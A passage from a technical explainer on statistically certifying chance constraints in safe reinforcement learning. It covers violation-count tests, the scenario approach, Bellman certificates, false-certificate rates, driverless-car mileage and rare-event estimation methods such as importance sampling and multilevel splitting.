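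A comparison method that penalized conditional value at risk did much worse, although that condition rejects fewer policies. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings of this method on IcyLake with a tolerance of 2%, and all of them ended with violation rates between 32% and 37%. On EcoAnt, the best setting's violation rate was about twice the tolerance. A less restrictive condition is of little use if the training data are too sparse for the algorithm to learn how to meet it. The result covers only one way of enforcing the condition, and other algorithms might do better.

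### Earlier methods

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, worked directly with the probability that a whole episode is safe and derived a formula for its gradient. Most training methods need a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. The standard formula for rewards credits each action with the rewards that come after it. The formula for safety is similar, but it credits each action with 1 if every step of the episode was safe, including the steps before the action, and with 0 otherwise.

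When the formula is estimated from one episode at a time, an unsafe episode produces no safety update. A second version learns to predict the chance of staying safe from the current step onward, so it can also use the safe part of an episode that later fails. Its results varied less than the first version's in the paper's experiments.

They tested both on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below a limit throughout the episode, with a required safety probability of 95%. Over ten training runs, the average share of safe test episodes was 93.3% with the first version and 95.3% with the second, compared with 89.0% with a constraint on the expected cost and 84.3% with no constraint.

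*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, there is always an optimal policy under a chance constraint that chooses between at most two actions in each state by flipping a weighted coin. The coin helps because the violation probability of a random mixture of policies is the weighted average of their violation probabilities. For example, driving at 1.5 meters per second in both aisles breaks the 1% limit, but driving both aisles at 2 meters per second in half the episodes and at 1 in the other half satisfies it with the same average speed.

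In a simulated navigation task, a policy without coin flips had to go around a dangerous area to keep its violation probability at 17%. A policy with coin flips sometimes went straight through and took a more cautious detour the rest of the time. Over 1,000 simulations, it had the same violation rate and a mean reward of 1.83, compared with 0.87 for the policy without flips. The advantage disappeared when the allowed violation probability was around 22%, because the policy without flips could then also take the direct route.

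Shen and colleagues approximate such a policy by training several ordinary policies under different limits and then computing the best mixture of two. Their tests on Safety Gym used limits on expected cost, so they give less direct evidence about chance constraints. A practical objection to flipping is that the mixture meets its limit by offsetting risky episodes with cautious ones, which does not protect someone standing in the aisle during a risky episode.

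### Checking the trained policy

Cantelli's inequality holds for the true mean and standard deviation, but training relies on estimates of them. Suppose the warehouse robot jams in 3% of episodes, with a cost of 1,000 each time and zero otherwise, so it violates a chance constraint with a 2% tolerance. About 22% of batches of 50 episodes would contain no jams, and their estimated mean and standard deviation would both be zero. The robot would then appear to meet the Cantelli condition with its whole budget unused. It would also appear to meet the conditional value at risk and Markov conditions.

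The published violation rates are counts as well. Tangri and Calliess counted violations in training episodes, while the policy was still changing, so their rates describe a series of policies rather than the final one. Chen and colleagues tested the finished lunar lander policies, using 200 episodes for each run. To show with 95% confidence that a policy is safe in at least 95% of episodes, a tester could allow at most four violations in 200. A policy with a true safety probability of 95.3%, the average for the better version, would meet the requirement but pass this test only about 4% of the time.

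A policy trained with a conservative substitute is more likely to pass a test that allows no violations. If its violation probability is a half to a quarter of the tolerance, as on IcyLake, it would pass about 22% to 47% of the time, compared with 5% for a policy exactly at the tolerance. Using a substitute therefore gives up some reward but makes the final test easier to pass. The tester still has to run that test on the finished policy or certify the policy another way, such as with the scenario approach or Lu and Yi's Bellman distributional certificates.

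## How a chance constraint is certified from samples

Certifying the warehouse robot's trained policy takes little more arithmetic than reporting a violation count. Most of the extra work comes before the test, when the tester must decide what result counts as a pass. Certification is harder if the designer used the same samples to choose the policy, because the policy will look good on those samples even if it is unsafe elsewhere. The calculation then has to account for that selection.

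### Testing a finished policy

The tester first writes down the cost budget, the tolerance δ, the error rate β, the number of episodes n and the test distribution. After that, nobody changes the policy. The tester runs n fresh episodes, counts the violations and computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound described earlier. The tester accepts the policy only if the bound is at most δ.

With δ = 1%, β = 5% and n = 299, only a run with no violations passes. Its bound is 0.997%, and a single violation would raise it to about 1.6%.

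Someone who ran 299 episodes with no plan, saw no violations and applied the formula afterwards would also get 0.997%. The certificate adds only a commitment to the conditions under which that calculation is valid. A reader who sees only "0 of 299" cannot tell whether the tester would still have stopped at 299 if episode 150 had been a violation, or whether the 299 episodes were the longest clean stretch in a longer test. The reader can answer both questions from the declared rule, provided that the tester recorded it before the test and followed it.

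*CORE-RL*, from October 2026, describes an acceptance test of this kind for buyers who cannot look inside a policy, such as a mobile-network operator whose vendor supplies the policy as a sealed program. The buyer can send it observations and receive actions, which is enough to count failures. The test uses a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 90%. An episode fails if the robot does not complete its task or if its cost exceeds 100.

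To test the procedure, the researchers trained one policy with each of four algorithms in each of three simulated environments. They ran every policy for 10,000 episodes per test condition. Each noise experiment had nine conditions, which combined three levels of sensor noise with three levels of action noise. A Bonferroni correction therefore reduced the error rate from 10% to 1.1% per condition.

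Without noise, only two of the 12 policies passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that limits the size of each policy update and adjusts a penalty for unsafe behavior. The table shows some of the algorithm's results. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. In SafetyPointGoal and SafetyCar, a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

| Environment and Gaussian noise | Task failed | Over budget | Either | Upper bound on either | Decision |
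|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt, none | 0.8% | 0 | 0.8% | 1.0% | accept |
| SafetyAnt, 5% on sensors | 92% | 0 | 92% | 93% | refuse |
| SafetyPointGoal, none | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | accept |
| SafetyPointGoal, 10% on actions | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% | accept |
| SafetyPointGoal, 10% on both | 63% | 15% | 68% | 69% | refuse |
| SafetyCar, none | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | refuse |

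The SafetyAnt policy had no safety violations in 10,000 noise-free episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.04% on its violation probability. It also had none with 5% sensor noise, so a test of safety alone would have accepted it with the same bound. But with that noise it failed its task in 92% of episodes, and its mean return fell from 2,863 to −52. Counting task failures as well as safety violations keeps a buyer from accepting a robot that avoids violations only because it can no longer do its task.

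The combined count hides the violation probability. In SafetyPointGoal, the failure rate rose from 2.9% without noise to 68% under the strongest Gaussian noise, but most of these failures were missed goals. The share of episodes over budget, which a chance constraint limits, rose from 2.1% to 15%. That is still three times the tolerance, so the policy would also have failed a test of safety alone.

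On SafetyCar, the policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, below the 5% tolerance, but it was refused because the bound was 5.1%. In a separate experiment, the same policy passed when its actions took effect five steps late, with 4.2% failures and a bound of 4.7%. A delay is unlikely to make a robot more reliable, and chance could plausibly produce a difference of 0.4 percentage points between two runs of 10,000 episodes. The refusal means that a run of that size did not provide enough evidence to certify the policy, and a longer test might have led to acceptance.

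The result also depends heavily on the declared budget, and a tester free to choose the budget after seeing the costs could certify almost any policy. The TRPO-Lagrangian policies were trained with a limit of 25 on their average cost, but the acceptance test used a budget of 100. *CORE-RL* reports that in SafetyPointGoal with small bounded disturbances, the upper bound, averaged over nine conditions, was 3.3% with a budget of 100, 20% with a budget of 50 and 48% with a budget of 25.

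With a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence, a tester needs 45 episodes if there are no failures, 306 if there are ten and 2,275 if there are 100. *CORE-RL* suggests that testers could save effort by starting with a few episodes and adding more only while a certificate still seems attainable. Extending a test in response to its results breaks the guarantee unless the tester uses a time-uniform bound.

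Although chance constraints are harder to train for than limits on average cost, they can be easier to certify. In noise-free SafetyPointGoal, 10,000 episodes put the upper bound on the failure probability within half a percentage point of the observed rate. The same episodes gave a mean cost of 29.3 with an upper bound of 44.3. The bound on the mean comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds

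(range of possible costs) × √( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

to the observed mean. Episode costs can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, so with β = 1.1% the formula adds 15. It has to allow for rare episodes of enormous cost that the sample happened to miss. A violation count needs no such allowance because each episode contributes only 0 or 1.

### Choosing a solution and certifying it with the same samples

A designer may want to use all the data to find a good solution and still know how often it will fail. Suppose an engineer must choose the warehouse robot's braking distance, the distance from a person at which it starts to brake. For each of n sampled episodes, a simulator gives the shortest braking distance that would have avoided contact. Shorter distances save time, so the engineer picks the shortest one that avoids contact in all n episodes, which is the largest of the n values.

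The engineer chose this braking distance to have no violations in the n episodes, so the clean record is not evidence in itself, though it would be for a robot whose design was already fixed. We can still calculate the chance of a bad choice. Let x* be the distance that would be too short in exactly a fraction δ of all episodes. The chosen distance has a violation probability above δ only if all n sampled values are below x*. Each value is below x* with probability 1 − δ, so all n are below it with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ.

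This is the clean-run formula, so with δ = 1% and β = 5%, the engineer needs 299 samples, the same number needed to test a finished policy.

The scenario approach extends this idea to designs with several numbers to choose. The designer looks for the cheapest solution that satisfies the safety requirement in every sampled scenario. Calafiore and Campi introduced the method in 2005 and published a formula for the number of samples in 2006. In 2008, Campi and Garatti proved a sharper result, which Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization with an Application to Power*, restate. If the solution consists of m numbers, called decision variables, the probability that its violation probability exceeds δ is at most

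Σ C(n, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n samples. The designer picks n large enough to bring this sum down to β.

The sum is the probability of seeing fewer than m violations in n episodes when the violation probability is exactly δ. A problem with m decision variables therefore needs as many samples as a test of a finished policy with m − 1 observed violations. Two variables need 473 samples, three need 628, and ten need about 1,570.

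The guarantee relies on a limit on the number of support scenarios, which are samples whose removal would change the solution. The braking example has one, the episode that required the longest distance. A convex problem with m variables has at most m support scenarios, however many samples there are. If one more sample is drawn and it violates the current solution, it must be a support scenario of the enlarged problem, because removing it would bring back the old solution. At most m of the n + 1 samples can be support scenarios, and the new one is no more likely than any other to be among them. The chance that it violates the solution is therefore at most m/(n + 1) on average. With ten variables and 1,570 samples, this is 0.64%. The binomial sum is more precise and also accounts for variation around the average.

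The sharper theorem made the method much cheaper. Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, give the 2006 formula as

n ≥ (2/δ) ln(1/β) + 2m + (2m/δ) ln(2/δ).

Geng and Xie also give a simple formula from 2009, n ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + m), for designers who don't want to evaluate a binomial sum. With a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, the three results compare as follows:

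| Decision variables | 2006 formula | 2009 formula | Binomial sum (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,661 | 800 | 299 |
| 2 | 2,723 | 1,000 | 473 |
| 10 | 11,216 | 2,600 | about 1,570 |

A problem is fully supported if it always has exactly m support scenarios. For these problems, the binomial sum is the exact probability of a bad solution, so it cannot be improved.

### What the scenario approach assumes

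The theorem requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, whose shape can be unknown. Each sampled requirement must be convex. The problem must have a unique best solution, and the solutions that satisfy all the samples must form a region with some volume.

The convexity condition applies to each scenario separately, so the method can be used even when the chance constraint allows a non-convex set of solutions. In the two-aisle example from the previous section, each aisle has a person in it in 1% of episodes, and the tolerance lets the robot drive fast in only one aisle. That set of solutions is non-convex, but in any single episode the constraint is either a speed limit in one aisle or no limit, and both are convex.

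With two speeds to choose, the engineer needs 473 samples. About 98% of datasets of that size contain at least one person in each aisle, in which case the scenario solution is to drive slowly in both. This is safe, but slower than the constraint requires. The method requires success in every sample, so it cannot deliberately allow the 1% of failures that the tolerance permits.

The method can be even more conservative when only a few samples determine the solution. In an example from Picallo and Dörfler, the solution is a point that must lie within a sphere of random radius. Only the smallest sampled radius matters, so there is a single support scenario however many variables there are. If the radius is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and there are ten variables, a solution based on 1,570 samples has an average violation probability of about 0.06%, a sixteenth of the tolerance.

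Later results recover some of this loss. A 2016 result by Campi and Garatti replaces the fixed δ with a bound that depends on how many support scenarios the designer finds after solving the problem. In the sphere example, finding only one support scenario lowers the bound from 1% to about 0.44%. Picallo and Dörfler combine this bound with an older technique, discarding a few of the most restrictive samples. The designer can then use some of the remaining tolerance to get a better solution, and the bound rises to account for the discarded samples.

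### Neural networks and held-out samples

The scenario theorem does not carry over directly to neural network policies because the safety constraint on each episode is not convex in the network's weights. Averaging the weights of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one. Geng and Xie point out that without convexity, the number of support scenarios can exceed the number of decision variables. The binomial sum then no longer applies.

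The bound could fail badly. In an extreme case, a flexible policy memorizes the sampled warehouse layouts, drives safely in those and crashes in all others. It has no violations in the n samples, but its violation probability is close to 100%. Every sample is a support scenario, because without it the policy would not have learned that layout. Real training produces less extreme versions of this problem, and the absence of violations in the training samples doesn't show how severe it is.

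Even if the theorem did apply, it would require too many samples. The policies in the *CORE-RL* experiments are small by current standards, but they have 4,096 weights between their two hidden layers alone. If each of those weights counts as a decision variable, a tolerance of 1% would require about 420,000 samples. The theorem also assumes that training finds the unique best solution and satisfies every sampled requirement exactly, but training does not do either.

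The alternative is to keep some samples out of training and test the finished policy on them. Geng and Xie describe a bound by Nemirovski and Shapiro that works for a candidate solution produced by any method. This bound is the same calculation as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It does not depend on the number of weights, so 299 held-out episodes without a violation certify a network with billions of weights as well as they certify a single braking distance. Every decision about the policy, including the choice of checkpoint, has to be made before the tester uses these episodes.

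Where convexity holds, though, the scenario theorem has an advantage over a held-out test. Suppose an engineer with 1,570 samples and ten variables uses 1,271 samples for the design and keeps 299 for a test that allows no violations. If the problem is fully supported, the design will pass only about 12% of the time, because optimization pushes it to the limit of what the design samples allow. Using all 1,570 samples for the design gives a certificate without a test. An engineer who prefers a held-out test should therefore build in a safety margin or run a longer test that allows some violations.

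### Bellman distributional certificates

Another way to certify a policy chosen from the data is to learn how the environment behaves, then calculate the violation probability for the worst environment consistent with the samples. Lu and Yi call the result a Bellman distributional certificate. Bellman methods solve a multi-step problem by working backward from the end. Lu and Yi's method applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions, in which later costs count for less than earlier ones.

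The method counts costs for a fixed number of steps, chosen so that all later costs add up to no more than a small allowance. It subtracts that allowance from the budget and rounds the remainder down to whole units, then rounds each cost up. With a budget of 1, an allowance of 0.05 and units of 0.1, the robot starts with nine units, and a cost of 0.23 uses three. After three such costs, any further cost counts as a violation, even if the true total is only slightly above 0.69. Rounding can therefore cause false alarms, but it never misses a real violation. Finer units reduce the false alarms but require more computation.

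Next, the method builds confidence sets for the transitions. For each combination of state and action, the learner draws n samples of the next state from a simulator and records the observed frequencies, p̂. The confidence set contains every probability distribution p that is close enough to them:

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ [ (r − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(M/β) ] / n.

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly p explains the observed frequencies. M is the number of state-action pairs, and r is the largest number of possible next states for any pair. With probability at least 1 − β, all M sets simultaneously contain their true distributions.

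Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs with two possible next states each, and one pair never led to a collision in 1,000 samples. With β = 5%, the right side of the condition is 0.0145. For an outcome that never occurred, the condition becomes −ln(1 − p) ≤ 0.0145, so the set includes collision probabilities of up to 1.44%. For a single pair, 1,000 samples without a collision would give a bound of 0.30%. The 1.44% limit is higher because it covers all 100 pairs together, and the (r − 1) ln(n + 1) term accounts for about half of that limit.

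The third part is a worst-case recursion. Let q(s, b, t) be the highest probability of a violation, given that the system is in state s at step t with b units of budget left. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is overdrawn and 0 otherwise. Working backward, the method computes

q(s, b, t) = max over p in the set of Σ p(s′) q(s′, b′, t + 1),

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the budget after paying for the action. If the robot's route includes two steps like the one above, and a collision at either would exhaust the budget, the worst-case probability is 1 − (1 − 0.0144)², or about 2.9%. The value at the starting state is an upper bound on the policy's violation probability.

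Finally, the method searches for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose worst-case violation probability is at most the tolerance minus a small deduction. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved", because there may still be a safe policy that the available samples cannot distinguish from an unsafe one.

The confidence sets describe the environment rather than a particular policy, so the bounds hold for all candidate policies at once, including one the algorithm picks after seeing the data. Testing candidates one by one would be impractical because episodes from one policy don't directly certify another, and with only 20 states and two actions, there are over a million ways to assign an action to each state.

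The method requires strong assumptions. The designer must know the costs and the cap r on the number of next states, and must be able to sample transitions from every state-action pair. The proof also assumes a solver that can find the best certified policy, and Lu and Yi do not claim that a solver can always do this in reasonable time. A robot that steers by camera has far too many possible states to list in a table, as this method requires.

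The number of samples depends on a safety margin ρ. Lu and Yi guarantee, with probability at least 1 − β, that the algorithm outputs a policy that satisfies the chance constraint. They also guarantee that the policy's return is close to that of the best policy whose violation probability, measured with the rounded budget, is at most δ − ρ. The part of the sample size needed for safety grows in proportion to 1/ρ², so halving the margin quadruples it. A matching lower bound shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can use fewer samples in the hardest cases.

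Margins also require many episodes in Lu and Yi's other algorithm, which trains a policy by gradient steps and then tests it on fresh episodes. The test uses 2 ln(2/β)/ρ² episodes for a single constraint, or about 74,000 with β = 5% and a margin ρ of one percentage point. The formula doesn't account for rare events varying less than common ones. For a tolerance of 2%, an exact binomial test could distinguish a policy with p = 1% from one with p = 2% equally reliably with roughly 2,300 episodes. A practitioner could substitute the exact test without changing the rest of the algorithm.

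Lu and Yi tested the table-based method on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a small power grid. A battery at one of the 14 nodes can charge, discharge or stay idle. The state consists of the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. The cost measures how badly transmission lines overload, and the tolerance is 15%. Lu and Yi repeated the learning process 60 times for each sample size.

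With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm produced a policy in 59 of the 60 trials. With smaller samples, the policies it produced were cautious, with a return of 4.452. With 5,000 samples, all 60 trials found the best policy that the chance constraint allows, with a return of 4.464. A comparison method that used the strict limit on average cost from Markov's inequality produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer.

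As the first section noted, the strict limit lowers the best possible return only slightly, so the number of samples is the more important result. The experiment shows that the worst-case calculation can be useful despite its caution, at least in a small problem with a loose tolerance. It provides little evidence about tolerances of 1% or less, which would require much narrower confidence sets.

### How often an issued certificate is wrong

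A procedure with an error rate of 5% issues a false certificate in at most 5% of tests, but more than 5% of the certificates it issues may be false. If most candidates are bad, the procedure issues few certificates, and most of those may go to bad candidates whose samples happened to contain few violations.

Suppose a company submits 100 robots to the 299-episode test with a tolerance of 1%. Five have a violation probability of 0.1%, and the other 95 have a probability of 1.2%. Each of the 95 has a 2.7% chance of passing, which is well within the test's error rate. On average, about 2.6 of them pass, along with 3.7 of the five that meet the tolerance, so about 41% of the certificates are false.

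Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured this effect for a procedure that certifies training data. The procedure gives each episode in a pool of recorded episodes a safety score and keeps those that score above a threshold. A policy then learns by imitating the selected episodes. The procedure certifies that at most 25% of them are over budget, with an error rate of 10%. The evidence is a random sample of 200 episodes from the pool, each labeled as over budget or not.

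The procedure tries up to 12 thresholds without needing a Bonferroni correction. It tests them in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one that fails. It can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first threshold whose selection is actually too unsafe. That single test has an error rate of 10%, so the overall error rate is also at most 10%. On the PointGoal1 task, this ordered testing issued certificates in 65% of trials, compared with about 30% with a Bonferroni correction.

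To check the guarantee, Haroon and Fleming drew 2,000 new samples of 200 labels for each of three versions of the scoring model. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Certificate issued | False certificate issued | False share of issued certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

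The third column is below 10% in every row, as the theorem guarantees. But all 283 certificates issued on PointGoal2 were false, because even the strictest threshold left more than 25% of unsafe episodes in the selection. The procedure correctly withheld a certificate about 95% of the time and issued one only when the sample was favorable by chance.

Dividing β by the probability of getting a certificate gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are false. For PointGoal1 this limit is 10%/65%, or about 15%. For PointGoal2 it is above 100%, which is uninformative. Someone who holds a single certificate doesn't know the probability of getting one, but Haroon and Fleming show how to estimate it from the same 200 labels. In their tests, the resulting limit was correct in all 24 cases in which the procedure issued certificates at least a tenth of the time. It was correct in only one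 of the 16 cases in which certificates were rarer, because the estimated probability was too high. A record of how many candidates the same tester has refused would also help estimate this probability, but a certificate published on its own doesn't include one.

The study also shows that a certificate for the selected episodes may not hold for the policies trained on them. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, within the 25% limit, but the policies trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies, using 100 episodes from each of five seeds. For Swimmer, the upper bound on the violation probability was 43% at 90% confidence. For PointGoal2, the upper bound was 32%, even though the average cost of about 21 was within the budget of 25.

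### Counts and certificates compared

The table applies each type of statement to the warehouse robot, with a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence. The assumptions in the second row also apply to the third.

| Statement | Claim | Assumptions | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count | The robot had no violations in these 299 episodes. | The monitor catches every violation, and the report includes every episode. | A missed violation or an omitted episode |
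| Count with an upper bound | The violation probability p is at most 1.0%. | The episodes are independent draws from the stated distribution, the policy is fixed, and the results did not influence the length of the test or the choice of policy. | Correlated episodes, different conditions in use, stopping when the count looked good, or reporting the best of several policies |
| Certificate for a finished policy | p is at most the tolerance of 1% that the tester set in advance. | The tester declared the budget, tolerance, confidence, length and test distribution beforehand and used fresh episodes. | Anything in the row above, a budget or tolerance chosen after seeing the costs, or a change to the policy after the test |
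| Certificate for an optimized solution | p is at most 1% for the solution chosen with these samples, without a separate test. | Scenario approach: independent samples, convex requirements, a unique best solution and a known number of decision variables. Bellman certificate: finitely many states and actions, known costs, a known cap on next states and independent samples of every transition. | Scenario approach: non-convex requirements, as with neural networks, or extra design choices left out of the number of variables. Bellman certificate: a cap that is too low, or a simulator whose transitions differ from the real ones. |

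## Violation rates too low to count

The warehouse could test a tolerance of 0.01% in two months, but some systems must be far safer. Aircraft engineers commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand systems running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not establish such low rates. They also considered a common remedy, running several separately written programs and choosing the output by vote. If the programs fail independently, they will almost never fail together. But showing that they fail independently takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

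Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used the earlier Bayesian argument that, without strong prior knowledge, a clean run gives only about an even chance of another of the same length. They also considered evidence from good development practice, earlier products and proofs, but doubted that it could fill so large a gap.

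The lower bound from Birbil and Chi means that better analysis of the same random tests cannot greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Each method below therefore replaces the missing episodes with an assumption.

### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

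Waymo has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts the total for all operators at about 300 million autonomous miles by December 2025, but this is a rough figure scaled up from Waymo's mileage, and pooled mileage is not enough to certify any one company's cars. The target also depends on the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. The target is 272 million miles at the lower rate and 214 million at the higher one.

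However, Waymo's miles included deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them and drove off. The upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles with no deaths, and counting only this death raises it to 1.75. A tester could exclude it because the Waymo car seems not to have been at fault, but the human rate includes such deaths too. The deaths alone therefore do not yet show that Waymo matches the national average. That average also includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo's miles were not all driven under one fixed policy because its software has changed over the years.

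The evidence is much stronger for more frequent harms. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than for human drivers.

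If deaths made up the same share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers, its death rate would also be about 95% lower. This is plausible, but there have been too few fatal crashes to check it. A car that avoids nearly all ordinary crashes could still have a rare fault that tends to cause fatal ones.

### Importance sampling

In a simulator, testers can choose the situations, so they can use importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in normal operation, and Q(x) its probability in the test, which testers raise for dangerous situations. To estimate the violation rate, they run n episodes, give each one the weight w = P(x)/Q(x), add up the weights of the episodes with violations, and divide by n.

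The estimate is unbiased, so it equals p on average over repeated tests. Each situation x contributes to that average its test frequency Q(x), times its weight P(x)/Q(x), times its chance of a violation. Q(x) cancels, leaving P(x) times the chance of a violation, which is the situation's contribution to p. This requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever a violation is possible.

Suppose the warehouse robot collides only when a person steps out from a blind corner. This happens in 0.1% of episodes, and the robot then hits the person 5% of the time, so p is 0.005%. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them with a person at the corner:

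| Situation | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Test episodes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at blind corner | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 25 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.005%, which is correct. Its standard error is about a fifth of its value, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.003% to 0.007%. Random testing would need around 500,000 episodes to be as precise.

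Now suppose the robot also skids on wet floors, which nobody has anticipated. Floors are wet in 0.1% of episodes, and the robot then collides 40% of the time. The true p is 0.045%, nine times the estimate. The 500 ordinary episodes include a wet floor only about once in every two tests, so there is an 82% chance that none of them ends in a collision. The tester then reports the same 0.005% and the same narrow interval. In most of the remaining tests, one collision from a skid, with a weight of 1.998, raises the estimate to 0.205%, more than four times the true value. These overestimates balance the more frequent underestimates, so the method is still unbiased, but someone who runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

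The interval is so narrow because the test found no collisions in ordinary episodes and the calculation treats their true rate there as zero. An exact bound would allow a collision rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary episodes, which is no tighter than the bound from 500 random episodes. The extra precision comes from assuming that the tester has found every important failure mode.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example of the same error. In a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, a method that learned where to sample missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A proposal with heavier tails, which samples more often far from the failures already found, reduced the problem. Another safeguard is to draw a fixed share of episodes from the original distribution, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of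 Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If that share is one half, as in the warehouse test, no weight can exceed 2. Limiting the weights makes a valid upper confidence bound possible, but the bound must still allow for failures that the sample missed.

### Learning where a policy fails

Testers may not know which situations are dangerous for a neural network policy. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to predict them. They tested this approach on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would have needed more episodes than the training to have a 95% chance of including a fall.

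The finished policy failed too rarely to provide useful training data for the predictor, so Uesato and colleagues used episodes from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker. The predictor learned to estimate the chance of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To search for a failure, the tester samples many starting situations, runs an episode from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until an episode fails.

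They estimated p by importance sampling, scaling each situation's normal frequency in proportion to the square root of its predicted risk. Relative to normal frequency, a starting position predicted to always lead to a fall gets ten times as many tests as one predicted to do so 1% of the time. The square root minimizes the variance of the estimate if the predictions are exact.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | With the predictor |
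|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, to find one failure (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving, to find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, to estimate p within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving, to estimate p within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |

The last two rows are for 95% confidence. The predictor saves less in those rows because an estimate of p has to cover all the common kinds of failure, while the search can stop at the first failure.

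The method assumes that weak and strong policies fail in similar situations. The predictor can get the overall failure rate wrong as long as it ranks situations well, because the weights correct for its errors. But if the last part of training introduces a new kind of failure, the weaker policies provide no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car, but a tester who could run that many episodes would not need the predictor.

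Researchers still use learned risk predictors. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, trained one on the current policy's own failures and used it mainly to choose training scenarios. With a second policy trained on those scenarios, failure rates fell by 59% to 67% on walking and manipulation tasks. They also record the sampling probabilities, so they can reweight test results. They warn that weights can become very large when the tester changes something at every step, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for its steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000.

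Language models have the same difficulty, because they write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a certain kind of output to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's weights to make that output more common, sample from the altered model, and correct the estimate using the probabilities that the two models assign to each sample. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the compute used to alter the model.

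The estimates are still rough. Each estimate for GPT-2 Small used 128 samples. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were off by no more than 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, on average across events. During training, the method monitors whether a few samples dominate the estimate and adjusts the altered model if they do. This check misses any type of bad output that the altered model never produces, so this method also assumes that the search has covered the important ways to fail.

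### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the warehouse robot, these could be coming within 1 meter of a person, then 50 centimeters, then 20 centimeters, then making contact. The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the simulator's state whenever the robot first comes within 1 meter. If 100 runs get that close, the tester starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh randomness, and counts how many reach 50 centimeters. If a tenth of the runs reach the next level each time, the estimate is

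0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01%.

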